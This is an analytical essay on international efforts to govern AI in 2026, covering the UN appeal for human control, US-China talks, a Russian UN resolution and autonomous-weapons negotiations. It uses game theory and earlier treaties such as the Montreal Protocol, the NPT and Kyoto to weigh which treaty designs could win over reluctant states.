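Britain, France, Italy and Poland, all likely supporters, also did not sign the 22-state appeal to keep AI under human control, according to DCNews' *22 de state susțin apelul pentru menținerea inteligenței artificiale „sub control uman”*, which draws on reporting by Politico. A missing signature is weak evidence of opposition, at least in France's case. Aguirre (2026), in *Statement*, published by the campaign group Future of Life Institute, counts President Macron among the leaders who pressed for stronger controls at the UN that same week.

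Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, told Politico that he would prefer a body like the IAEA inside the UN, but he wanted to keep other options open so that nobody would reject the idea merely because the UN was involved. Norway's prime minister hoped that the G7 and Britain's coming presidency of the G20 would take up the idea. Both were trying to accommodate an American president who distrusts the UN.

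### What Washington and Beijing will discuss

President Trump addressed the General Assembly the day after the launch. He said that the United States "totally rejects" any attempt to build a "globalist scheme" to control AI, and he likened warnings about AI to warnings about climate change. He objected to other countries having a say, but he accepted some oversight at home. RedState's *Trump* (2026) reproduces a passage in which he promised to have the Justice Department watch the technology and said that law enforcement could "rein things in" if necessary.

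The United States had already opposed a UN body that had no regulatory power. In February the General Assembly voted 117 to 2 to approve a 40-member scientific panel to study AI's effects and risks. Only Paraguay joined the United States in opposing it, according to Shorouk News' *الموافقة على لجنة أممية لبحث تأثير الذكاء الاصطناعي رغم اعتراض أمريكا*. The American delegate, Lauren Lovelace, called the panel a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and said her country would not cede authority over AI to international bodies that authoritarian governments might influence.

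China takes nearly the opposite position in public. At a Security Council meeting in September, its ambassador, Fu Cong, called for restrictions on AI and close cooperation on safety, according to CNews' *Россия добилась принятия в ООН своей резолюции о развитии ИИ* (2026). He accused certain major powers of using monopoly and "digital hegemony" to preserve their technological superiority. Xi Jinping had said in July that no single country should dominate AI. These statements are weak evidence that China would be a better treaty partner, because it risks little by calling for restrictions that the United States is certain to refuse. China has not said that it would admit foreign inspectors to its data centres, and it did not sign a statement that merely raised the possibility of verification.

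The two governments do talk about AI. Beijing confirmed in May that they would hold a formal dialogue on AI governance, and South China Morning Post's *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms* (2026) traced their interest to a shared worry about terrorists and criminal gangs. Negotiators discussed AI again before Xi's visit to Washington in September, and China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called those talks candid and constructive. After the visit, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). The Trump administration now uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, so the title does not mean that the talks are about superintelligence in the usual sense.

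US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the purpose of the talks in November, saying that the United States and China were setting up a direct channel to warn each other quickly of serious AI incidents. He also expected them to compare methods of testing advanced models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026).

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions. The Chinese news agency Xinhua gave a milder account, in which Xi said the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), which carries both versions, mentions no signed text and no formal session of the new dialogue.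 Bessent also said the United States would restrict sales of advanced chips to China.

A warning channel is useful to both countries even if they distrust each other, and unlike a limit on training, it does not require either to give up any capability. The dialogue is therefore evidence that the two governments accept that they share some danger, but it is weak evidence of whether they would accept a treaty.

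### The Second Committee's vote

In Barbados on 23 November, Guterres called on UN members to develop, within a year, a "principles-based multilateral framework for AI risk management" with independent oversight (The Times of Israel, *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*, 2026). Such a framework need not be a treaty. Guterres leaves office at the end of 2026, so his successor will have to press members to meet the deadline.

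Two days later the UN announced that the General Assembly's Second Committee, which handles economic and development questions, had approved a Russian draft resolution on AI by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) reports these figures from a UN press release. 72news.ru's *Комитет ГА ООН одобрил российскую резолюцию об искусственном интеллекте* (2026), citing the Russian agency TASS, dates the vote to 24 November and gives 42 abstentions. The full Assembly was due to decide in December.

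The draft resolution would affirm the UN's role in bringing countries together to discuss civilian uses of AI in development. It would also support the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a UN forum for all member states. Vedomosti's *В Генассамблее ООН приняли резолюцию по ИИ, предложенную Россией* (2026) adds that the draft warns against a handful of companies and states monopolising AI, calls for wider access for developing countries, and expressly excludes military uses. Even if the Assembly adopts it, the resolution will be a recommendation to governments, not a treaty, and will not regulate any AI system.

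The United States objected that the draft favoured particular technologies and approaches. Ireland, speaking for the European Union, said the draft departed from an earlier commitment and was an attempt to influence a separate UN process on digital policy before the real discussions there had begun. Canada, speaking also for Australia and New Zealand, called its objections mainly procedural. Russia's deputy ambassador, Dmitry Chumakov, said Western governments were resisting technology sharing and using procedure as a pretext.

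Chumakov's explanation may be partly right, but some of the 57 states that voted against the draft support AI rules. Norway voted against it two months after helping to launch the call for control of frontier AI. America's European allies had voted for the scientific panel in February. The EU has binding AI rules at home and has ratified the Council of Europe's convention, but it objected to this text, which Russia wrote and states including Belarus and North Korea co-sponsored.

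The 79 votes in favour are just as hard to interpret. They came from about 41 per cent of the UN's 193 members, including China, India and Brazil. Nakanune.ru's *Комитет ООН поддержал российскую резолюцию по регулированию ИИ* (2026) also lists Egypt, Iran and Qatar. According to Vedomosti, 140 countries supported a Chinese resolution in 2024 with a similar aim, to help developing countries gain access to AI. Many governments evidently preferred the goal to Russia's version of it. Mexico voted in favour but asked the others to respect the mandates the Assembly had already given the panel and the dialogue.

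### Autonomous weapons as a test of the narrow approach

Dalton and Chang expect states to agree more easily on a discrete problem such as autonomous weapons than on AI in general. The review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which ended in Geneva on 21 November, was a good test of that view. Seven countries (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) proposed opening negotiations on rules to prevent or limit machines killing without human control.

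Their proposal failed. The conference agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, and CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) notes that this left open whether any future measures would be binding. Any of the convention's 128 parties could block an agreement under the consensus rule. Activists blamed Russia and the United States for weakening the text. Both want more freedom to develop such weapons, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, still called the result a "significant achievement", though she conceded that Guterres had wanted a binding deal that year.

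The consensus rule explains only part of this. In 1995 the same forum, under the same rule, banned laser weapons designed to blind people permanently. That subject was also narrow, but few armies depended on such lasers, and the United States dropped its objections to a ban shortly before the conference. Autonomous drones are far more valuable to the armies building them. Governments avoided the consensus rule by negotiating a treaty on cluster munitions elsewhere, but the major military powers did not join it.

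The Geneva result is therefore evidence against the claim that a narrow subject is enough. Narrowing the subject removes many side issues, but the major military powers may object to the issue that remains. The Geneva result is weaker evidence against precise rules, because states have not agreed on any to test.

The record of 2026 does not divide states into one camp that wants AI rules and another that rejects them.

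| State | September statement, at launch | Russian draft, November | Rules on autonomous weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Absent | Objected | Opposes binding rules |
| Russia | Absent | Wrote it | Opposes binding rules |
| China | Absent | In favour | Said in 2018 that it favoured a ban on use, but with a very narrow definition |
| India | Absent | In favour | Voted in 2023 against the General Assembly's first resolution on them |
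| Brazil | Absent | In favour | Proposed negotiations |
| New Zealand | Absent | Objected | Proposed negotiations |
| Ireland | Signed | Objected, for the EU | Proposed negotiations |

Whether a state resists a binding rule on AI depends on what the rule covers, who wrote it and what the state would have to give up. Russia wants the UN to take a central role in discussing civilian AI but sees no need for further limits on military AI. Ireland favours binding rules on weapons but opposed Russia's text on civilian AI.

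### Leads, profits and secrets

States' reasons for refusing also depend on the kind of treaty. A dedicated convention would normally give all its members the same duties, but a nonproliferation-style treaty would not.

Trump stated the fear of losing a lead most plainly when he told the Assembly that "whoever wins super intelligence, wins". In *Global AI governance*, Roberts, Hine and colleagues (2024) explain that governments treat AI as a source of advantage over rivals because a single technical advance can bring both economic and military benefits. This gives the United States more reason to resist a dedicated convention than a nonproliferation-style treaty, because the leader would give up the most under equal limits. A nonproliferation-style treaty could protect the American lead, as the NPT protected five nuclear arsenals. But Washington already restricts advanced chips through its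 own export controls, which it can change at will without giving other countries anything in return.

China has the opposite worry, that a treaty freezing AI capabilities at their present level might lock it into second place. Its response to a nonproliferation-style treaty would depend on whether it was included in the privileged group. Mallaby's plan would include China, but a club of American allies would not.

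AI's commercial value also makes governments hesitate to accept binding rules. Trump vowed not to allow the "destruction" of the AI industry, which drives much of America's economic growth. But companies and governments do not always want the same thing. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic told the Security Council in September that they wanted international cooperation and common standards for testing models. *Donald Trump is trying to rename AI*, in the Indian Express, mentions the suspicion that established companies welcome rules that smaller competitors can't afford to follow. A shared testing standard might add little to the largest developers' costs, but a cap on training would hurt them badly.

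This reason applies to both kinds of treaty, though each would burden different states. A dedicated convention with strict limits would fall hardest on the United States and China, where the leading developers are. Nonproliferation rules would burden countries that hoped to build their own AI industry, as well as chip companies that would lose customers.

The risk of exposing secrets matters most to states with advanced laboratories, large intelligence agencies or military AI programmes, such as the United States, China, Russia and Israel. None of the 2026 UN texts would have introduced inspections, so governments had no occasion to object to them, and their earlier behaviour is a better guide. The United States rejected biological weapons inspections in 2001, partly to protect business secrets, and a data centre may hold more secrets than a pharmaceutical plant.

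In September 2026 Anthropic went further than any of these governments by committing to give independent evaluators permanent, employee-level access to its systems. This suggests that some form of outside scrutiny is tolerable, but an evaluator working in the same country under an agreed contract is a smaller risk than an inspector from a rival country. Secrecy is a bigger obstacle to a nonproliferation-style treaty, which would not work without inspections, than to a dedicated convention, which could require only national regulation and incident reports, though a convention that capped training would also need inspectors.

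### Distrust and disagreement

Governments that would both prefer restraint can fail to agree because each doubts the other. Suppose a government values mutual restraint at 4. Racing is worth 3 to it if its rival holds back and 2 if the rival races as well, while holding back alone is worth 0. If p is the probability that the rival complies, restraint is the better choice only when

4p ≥ 3p + 2(1 − p)

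The government must therefore be at least two-thirds sure that its rival will comply. If it believes that falling behind would be a disaster, worth −4 instead of 0, it must be about 86 per cent sure.

Neither Washington nor Beijing has that much confidence. Asia Times (2026) reports that Chinese state media and commentators saw the American request for AI talks as a sign that Washington feared losing the race, and expected it to tighten controls on China's AI industry anyway. They pointed to the AI partnerships China had formed in July with 28 countries, mostly developing ones. Roberts and colleagues recount that a Chinese delegate at the first Security Council meeting on AI, in 2023, argued that American export controls undermined the prospects for cooperation. Lovelace's remark about authoritarian influence partly concerned distrust of institutions. A neutral inspectorate might not reassure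 a government that expects its rival to influence the inspectors.

Distrust among states is a greater obstacle to a treaty on the nonproliferation model, because one hidden violation could defeat its purpose. Distrust hardly matters for a convention against algorithmic discrimination, but it would be just as much of an obstacle to a dedicated convention that limited the training of frontier models.

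Some governments also doubt that the danger is large enough to justify a treaty. Trump's comparison with climate change implied that the warnings are exaggerated, though he also told the Assembly that "we have to be careful". Other governments agree that AI is dangerous but disagree about which dangers it poses. Roberts and colleagues found little consensus even among the main regulatory powers in 2024. The EU preferred new legislation and the United States a lighter approach, while China combined industry self-discipline with laws on particular issues. Researchers also disagree about whether to give priority to threats to humanity's survival or to harms that people already suffer.

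This disagreement is a bigger problem for a nonproliferation-style treaty, whose members would have to agree on which AI capability must not spread. A broad dedicated convention can cover several concerns, so states with different fears can all join, but its terms are often vague as a result. Every member of the G20 has endorsed fairness in AI, but Roberts and colleagues note that the EU took this as a reason to restrict facial recognition, while China permitted systems that identify people's ethnicity.

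### Unequal rules and unequal means

Many developing countries object to rules that would make permanent the gap between states with advanced AI and states without it. Cuba told the Second Committee that developing countries needed a meaningful role in creating AI and setting its rules. China makes the same complaint, both for them and for itself, when it criticises monopoly. India has been making this kind of objection the longest, and its officials have condemned the NPT's division of states as "nuclear apartheid". India has not given this objection as the reason for its absence from the September statement. The writer in The Indian Express thinks India could still help widen the coalition, since it has working relations with both Washington and the developing world.

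Resentment of a two-tier order would be a much bigger obstacle to a nonproliferation-style treaty than to a dedicated convention, because such a treaty is unequal by design. An AI version of the NPT would also inherit half a century of complaints about how the nuclear states kept their promises. The September statement says that oversight must not widen the gap in access to AI's benefits, which is meant to answer this objection in advance.

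States may also resist a dedicated convention because of who wrote it. Roberts and colleagues point out that some states have refused to ratify Council of Europe conventions that they had no part in drafting, and have pushed for a more representative UN process. Russia, for example, never joined the Council of Europe's 2001 convention on cybercrime. It promoted a UN treaty instead, which the General Assembly adopted in December 2024. If a small group of rich democracies wrote an AI convention, China or Russia might likewise promote a UN alternative.

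Some governments lack the means to take part. Zambia abstained on the Russian draft because nobody had secured the money for developing and least developed countries to participate meaningfully in the next Global Dialogue. Implementation is harder still. All 193 member states of UNESCO adopted its recommendation on AI ethics in 2021, but Roberts and colleagues report that fewer than a quarter had since worked with the organisation to implement its policy tools. They stress that states faced no consequences for inaction because the recommendation is voluntary. Another likely reason is a lack of trained staff, which making the same duties binding would not fix.

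Limited capacity is a bigger obstacle to a dedicated convention than to a treaty on the nonproliferation model. A convention covering safety tests, discrimination and incident reports would require every member to have competent regulators. A nonproliferation treaty would require less of a country with no frontier laboratory and few advanced chips, mainly that it control what crosses its borders. The IAEA already exempts states with very little nuclear material from most routine inspections, and an AI inspectorate could do the same for states with very little compute.

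### The American Senate

A treaty needs the approval of two-thirds of the senators present, or 67 votes if all 100 attend. In almost any Senate of recent decades, a president would have needed votes from both parties to get an AI treaty approved. The Senate approved the NPT by 83 votes to 15 in 1969 and the Chemical Weapons Convention by 74 to 26 in 1997. It rejected the nuclear test ban treaty by 51 votes to 48 in 1999, and some opponents argued that other countries could cheat without detection.

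The Senate requirement applies equally to both kinds of treaty. Under either model, a treaty with deep obligations will be harder to get through the Senate than one that mostly restates existing law. At present, the first obstacle is the administration, which rejects international control of AI and so has no reason to send the Senate a treaty. The Senate would become the main obstacle only under a president who reversed that position.

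The Senate has also limited what American diplomats could offer while negotiations were still under way. In July 1997, five months before governments adopted the Kyoto Protocol, it resolved by 95 votes to 0 that the United States should not sign a climate agreement that set new limits on rich countries but none on developing ones over the same period. The protocol set no limits on developing countries, including China, and President Clinton never submitted it to the Senate for approval. An AI treaty that gave China lighter duties because its developers were behind would probably meet the same objection.

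## Which treaty terms could bring reluctant states in?

A treaty's drafters can change what a government gains by joining and what it loses by staying out, even though they can't make it trust its rivals. Suppose two rival countries must each choose whether to race towards the most advanced AI or hold back. The payoffs below are illustrative, not estimates.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
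| **A holds back** | 3 each | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| **A races** | A gets 4, B gets 0 | 1 each |

If B holds back, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. A therefore does better by racing whatever B does, and the same is true of B. Both race and get 1, although each would get 3 if both held back. This is a prisoner's dilemma.

The payoff for racing while the rival holds back may be 2 rather than 4, because the winner of a race to uncontrolled AI may not benefit for long. In that case, a country that expects its rival to hold back gets 3 by doing the same and 2 by racing, so mutual restraint is stable. Mutual racing is also stable, because a country that expects its rival to race gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. With these payoffs, a government should hold back if it thinks there is at least a 50% chance that its rival will too.

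Researchers disagree about whether the AI race is a prisoner's dilemma or a trust dilemma. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models it as a prisoner's dilemma, because defeat by a rival looks immediate while the danger from misaligned AI looks distant. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) cites work by Katzke and Futerman and by Young, who call it a trust dilemma, in which restraint is the sound choice for governments that take the dangers of racing seriously. If they are right, a treaty mainly has to reassure each side that the other will show restraint. If the race is a prisoner's dilemma, the treaty has to change the payoffs.

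The two countries may also start from unequal positions. Finke assumes the United States is about seven months ahead of China and notes that the incentive to sign may depend heavily on this gap. According to *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), even a country with an 80 per cent chance of winning the race might do better under a treaty. Suppose a treaty is worth 1 to the leader, victory 1.5, and defeat or catastrophe 0. If the race has a 20 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe, racing is worth 0.8 × 0.8 × 1.5 = 0.96, slightly less than the treaty. If victory is worth 2, racing is worth 1.28, and the leader does better to stay out of the treaty unless the country behind offers concessions.

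### Joining is easier than complying

A clause could keep the treaty from binding either country until both have ratified it. Under the first payoffs, if A ratifies and B does not, both stay free to race and get 1 each, as they would have if A hadn't ratified. If B ratifies too, both can get 3. Ratifying first therefore doesn't lower A's payoff, provided that A doesn't slow down before B joins.

Once the treaty binds both countries, though, either can still try to get 4 by racing in secret. Complying is at least as good as cheating only if

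4 − (chance of detection × penalty) ≤ 3

so the chance of detection times the penalty must be at least 1. If inspectors catch half of all violations, a penalty of 2 is enough. If they catch one in ten, the penalty must be 10, which is more than twice what a successful cheat would get. A country that expects its rival to cheat undetected will not want to ratify at all, because it could end up with 0.

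The penalty must also come early enough to matter. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) studies a game with the same order of payoffs, in which nobody can reverse a breakthrough that inspectors discover too late. In that game, the largest verification burden a country will accept depends on how much better mutual restraint is than an open race. Here the difference is 3 − 1 = 2.

Someone also has to impose the penalty. The economist Scott Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, contrasts two attempts to do this. When the United States put tariffs on imported steel in 2002 and the WTO ruled against them, the European Union prepared tariffs on American goods, including Florida citrus fruit, and President Bush lifted the steel tariffs before the European ones took effect. Under the Kyoto Protocol, a country that exceeded its emission limit by 100 tonnes was supposed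 to cut an extra 130 tonnes in the next period. But that country also had to agree to its next limit, so it could insist on a looser one and escape the punishment.

### Depth against participation

Barrett's *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994) starts from the premise that no outside authority can enforce a treaty between states. A treaty therefore has to be self-enforcing, meaning that its members must find it worthwhile to stay in and comply, and to punish any member that does not.

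Bringing reluctant states into a treaty is harder with many countries than with two. Lecture slides from Ruhr University Bochum (2021) set out a simple version of Barrett's model, in which a treaty takes effect only if enough countries join. Suppose each of ten countries can spend 1 on a measure that gives every country, including itself, a benefit of 0.3. Four members are enough to make acting worthwhile, since each then gains 4 × 0.3 = 1.2. A fifth country would spend 1 to add only 0.3 to its own benefit, so it stays out and benefits from the others' efforts. None of the four will leave, because the treaty would collapse if any of them did.

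| Benefit to each country when one country acts | Members | Total gain | Total gain if all ten joined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 7 | 3.5 | 5 |
| 0.3 | 4 | 8 | 20 |
| 0.9 | 2 | 16 | 80 |

The treaty achieves 70 per cent of the possible gain when that gain is small, but only 20 per cent when it is large. *International Cooperation and the International Commons* (Barrett, 1999) calls a similar result "depressing". Large gains from cooperation require stiff penalties against countries that stay out, but these usually hurt the countries that impose them, so the threat is hard to believe.

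Barrett also argues that a treaty strong enough to stop countries from staying out will stop them from cheating too, because the worst a cheat can do is behave like a non-member. This argument works for pollution that other countries can measure. It works less well for AI because they can see a government leave a treaty but may not see a secret training run.

Negotiators can make a treaty "narrow but deep", with few members and demanding obligations, or "broad but shallow". A treaty that everybody joins may still fail because each member does too little. *On Commitment Levels and Compliance Mechanisms* cites Downs and colleagues' example of a plan for the Mediterranean that won consensus by dropping any meaningful restrictions. For climate change, Barrett prefers the broad option because cutting emissions costs less in total when more countries take part. AI institutions face the same choice.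 *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)* (2026) contrasts clubs of like-minded states with wide coalitions built around access and development, which accept less demanding rules in order to attract more members.

Stricter terms don't always go with lower membership. Among more than 200 environmental treaties, those with precise duties had fewer members, but clauses on monitoring and enforcement made no clear difference, and those that provided aid had more members. Countries may have joined the treaties with monitoring because the duties were easy, so this doesn't prove that they would accept inspections of their data centres. The findings do suggest that adding benefits such as aid can attract members more effectively than weakening a treaty's terms.

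### Minimum participation

Drafters can make a treaty's entry into force depend on how many states ratify it, what share of the problem those states account for, or whether particular named states ratify it. The Montreal Protocol required at least eleven ratifications from countries that together accounted for two-thirds of world consumption of the chemicals it controlled. It took effect in January 1989, less than sixteen months after governments adopted it.

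The Kyoto Protocol used a similar formula, with much less success. To take effect, it needed 55 ratifications, including industrial countries responsible for 55 per cent of all industrial countries' carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. After the United States refused to ratify, the treaty could not reach that share without almost every other large emitter. Barrett recounts that Canada and Japan, worried about losing industry to countries without limits, demanded generous credit for carbon absorbed by forests before they would ratify. The threshold protected members from having to act alone, but it also gave reluctant states a chance to weaken the treaty.

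Either kind of treaty could set a ratification threshold for entry into force. The NPT required ratification by the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and forty other states. A simple count would be a poor choice for AI, since fifty countries without frontier laboratories could bring a treaty into force without restraining anyone. A threshold based on compute, or one that named the United States and China, would remove each leading state's fear of being bound alone. The main objection is that any named state could block the treaty by refusing to ratify, which is how the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty has been kept from entering into force.

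### Trade restrictions on non-members

The Montreal Protocol also banned trade with non-members in ozone-depleting chemicals and products that contained them. Barrett explains that such a ban gives the remaining countries a reason to join once enough others have. Suppose joining costs a country 10 units, and staying out costs it 1 unit in lost trade for every member. The country stays out if there are five members but joins if there are fifteen.

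India was planning to expand its production of these chemicals and at first refused to join. It changed its mind in 1992, as its potential export market shrank and members promised to help pay for the transition, according to Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail*. Barrett reports that the members never had to impose the ban on anyone. Their threat was believable because carrying it out would have benefited them by stopping production from moving to countries without limits.

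The Chemical Weapons Convention has a similar rule. Since 2000 it has barred members from trading Schedule 2 chemicals, such as the mustard gas ingredient thiodiglycol, with non-members. American chemical companies lobbied the Senate to approve the convention, partly because they feared losing exports. But Egypt, Israel and North Korea have never ratified it. Trade restrictions seem to work better on countries with goods to sell than on those with strong security reasons to stay out.

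*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a nonproliferation agreement for AI, the "Secure Compute Agreement", under which countries that produce advanced chips would export them only to countries with adequate rules. Importers would join to keep their access to chips. Exporters would have a reason to enforce the rule because a "compute haven" with lax regulation, comparable to a tax haven, would undercut their companies and weaken their security. By the paper's own account, the controls would encourage smuggling and rival supply chains, increase tension with China and create a hierarchy of states that large chip importers such as Saudi Arabia might resent.

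Countries can ban chip exports without a dedicated convention, but they need one to ban AI services or products made with AI, because members must first agree on what makes an AI system acceptable. Threatening either ban would be least effective against the most powerful states, since other countries would have trouble giving up American chips and models, and few could afford to cut off trade with China.

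### Certifying whole countries

The fullest plan to apply trade restrictions to AI comes from Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*. They propose an International AI Organization that would judge how well governments regulate AI, and would leave the regulation of companies to those governments:

1. The organisation sets minimum standards for civilian AI, in cooperation with national regulators.
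2. It certifies each country that has adopted the standards and can enforce them.
3. Certified countries pass laws against importing goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries.
4. They may also stop exporting chips and other AI inputs to uncertified countries.

Aviation already works much like this. ICAO audits how governments oversee their airlines, and the United States can bar the airlines of any country that falls short of ICAO's standards.

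Trager and colleagues suggest, as one possible standard, that governments license AI models trained with more than 10^24 FLOP, the companies that train them, and data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. The MIRI draft would prohibit new training above the same level of compute. Under Trager and colleagues' proposal, national regulators would inspect their own companies. This reduces the risk that international inspectors learn and leak technical secrets, which is one of the strongest reasons for states to refuse inspections. But the international organisation would have to trust national regulators, including American and Chinese ones.

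The most original part of the plan is an optional rule under which a country would have to enforce the trade restrictions against uncertified countries to keep its own certification. Normally a government has to find the political will to punish a violator, and each government hopes that another will do it. Under this rule, punishment is the default, and governments would have to act together to stop it. But if a major market left, other countries might follow, and the restrictions could collapse.

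The import rule is probably the plan's weakest point. The Montreal negotiators intended to ban products made using ozone-depleting chemicals, even if the products no longer contained any, but experts judged this impracticable and members never adopted it. Tracing AI through supply chains would be at least as hard, because a customs officer can't tell whether a foreign engineer used an uncertified model to design a car part. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that software is harder to control than physical goods. Members could check chips and direct access to AI models more easily, so those would be better places to start.

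Trade law is another possible obstacle. Barrett thinks the Montreal ban conflicts with the non-discrimination principle in world trade rules, although as of 1999 no country had complained. Trager and colleagues expect well-designed AI restrictions to survive a WTO challenge. WTO panels would weigh the importance of a restriction's aim and its contribution to that aim against its effect on trade, and would ask whether a less restrictive alternative was reasonably available. Standards that many countries had agreed on would help. A broad import ban that did little for safety would be harder to defend.

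Restrictions on non-members also recreate a two-tier order, which is the main complaint about the NPT. The NPT reserves its privileged status for countries that tested a nuclear weapon before 1967, whereas any country could earn AI certification by meeting the standards. That matters little to a government that can't afford a competent regulator or had no part in writing the standards. Trager and colleagues therefore propose that the organisation monitor companies on behalf of governments that request it, and that its board include countries without frontier AI. They also consider reserving board seats for the countries with the most advanced AI industries, as the IAEA does for nuclear technology, which would restore some of the hierarchy.

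The plan needs standards written for AI, but Trager and colleagues don't think it strictly needs a treaty, because national trade laws would provide the incentive. They cite the Financial Action Task Force, which sets rules against money laundering and lists countries with weak controls. They report that 76 per cent of countries complied with its recommendations in 2022, up from 36 per cent in 2012, though they caution that it is hard to measure how much laundering this prevented. Their plan leaves out military and intelligence AI, so it could not restrain a government that builds dangerous systems for itself.

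### Benefits and help with costs

Shared benefits attract states to a treaty only if non-members can't get them. The NPT promised its members peaceful nuclear technology, but suppliers also sold reactors to some countries outside the treaty, and since 2008 India has been able to buy nuclear fuel without joining. The WTO is better at reserving benefits for members. Barrett notes that neither the United States nor the EU considered leaving during the steel dispute, and he attributes this to the low trade barriers that members enjoy and could deny to outsiders.

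An AI treaty could offer access to computing power, safety tools or models for medicine and science. This offer fits a nonproliferation design because it resembles the NPT's bargain. It may not attract the United States or China, which already have these things. It could also spread the capabilities that the treaty is meant to control, as sharing civilian nuclear technology did.

Help with the costs of compliance has a better record. In 1990 the members of the Montreal Protocol created a Multilateral Fund, through which rich countries pay developing countries' costs of giving up ozone-depleting chemicals. Rich countries had contributed $2.27 billion by July 2007. Barrett thinks the payments also made the protocol's threat of trade restrictions fairer, since some countries may damage the environment but have no interest in protecting it. He thinks payments alone would not have been enough,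 because rich countries also needed a reason to keep paying.

Aid would suit either design, but a broad convention would need it more, since it would require every member to test systems, report incidents and supervise companies. Payments can, however, encourage the activity they are meant to reduce. Under a Kyoto scheme that rewarded cuts in greenhouse gases, some refrigerant makers could earn almost twice as much from destroying a waste gas called HFC-23 as from selling their product, which gave them a reason to produce more of both. Paying for inspectors and testing staff would be safer than paying countries to shut down data centres, since some might build data centres just to be paid for closing them.

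### Duties that rise over time

Governments may accept a duty that takes effect in ten years even if they would refuse one that takes effect today. The Montreal Protocol gave developing countries easier limits at first but required them to reach the same end point as rich ones. They had until 2010 to stop using CFCs, fourteen years longer than rich countries, with limited exceptions. Barrett contrasts these permanent cuts with Kyoto's limits, which lasted only five years, too short to change investment in power plants that run for forty or fifty. He concludes that climate duties should be able to tighten but not weaken.

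The increases need to be binding. Before the Paris climate agreement, Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg ran an experiment in which players contributed poker chips to a common pot to avoid a catastrophe, without knowing exactly how many chips that would take. According to Inside Climate News, players promised more when they could review one another's pledges, but they contributed barely more. The same could happen if governments set their own AI limits and relied on criticism to enforce them, especially since nobody knows exactly which systems would be dangerous.

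A timetable for AI would have to use AI-specific measures, such as compute limits or testing requirements, but drafters could attach it to either a nonproliferation treaty or a broad convention. The NPT illustrates the problem with omitting a timetable, since its disarmament duty has no deadline. But a slow start is more dangerous for AI than it was for refrigerants, because a compute limit has to fall every year just to keep the same capability out of reach. Lighter early duties for the country that is behind would also give it time to catch up, so the leader would probably object.

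### Starting with a few states

About two dozen countries joined the Montreal Protocol at the start, and every country eventually joined. The world trade system also grew from a small group, from 23 founding members in 1947 to 166 WTO members today. Stephen Andersen, who worked on ozone at the US Environmental Protection Agency, told Inside Climate News that the chemical industry opposed the protocol until the signing and then quickly began looking for substitutes. Other observers give more credit to DuPont's interest in selling those substitutes. Both explanations are compatible with starting small, because even a limited treaty can create a market for companies that adapt early.

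Some voluntary AI groups have also grown. *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) counts 47 adherents to the OECD's recommendation on AI in 2024, nine of them from outside the organisation. It also counts 54 states and the European Union in the Friends Group that came out of a G7 initiative. Neither the recommendation nor the G7 initiative is binding, so this growth is weak evidence of how many states would join a demanding treaty.

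A treaty that starts with few members can also start with shallow commitments. In the model in *A dynamic analysis of international environmental agreements under partial cooperation*, a small coalition can grow large over time, and loose agreements leave everyone better off than tight ones, even though they don't last as long. That result depends on members being able to contribute gradually, as they can with climate change. It would not apply to a treaty meant to stop every dangerous training run. *How to Enforce Climate Agreements with Trade Measures*, by Barrett and co-authors, favours agreements on individual sectors, tied to trade access, which suggests another way to begin with AI.

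A small founding group could write either kind of treaty. Trager and colleagues say a club of aligned countries could agree faster and share sensitive information more easily, but outsiders would be less likely to accept its rules as legitimate. Which states start the group therefore matters more than how many do. A group led by the United States without China might set standards that much of the world adopted to keep its access to chips, but it would give China a reason to build a rival group and leave one of the two leading developers free to race.
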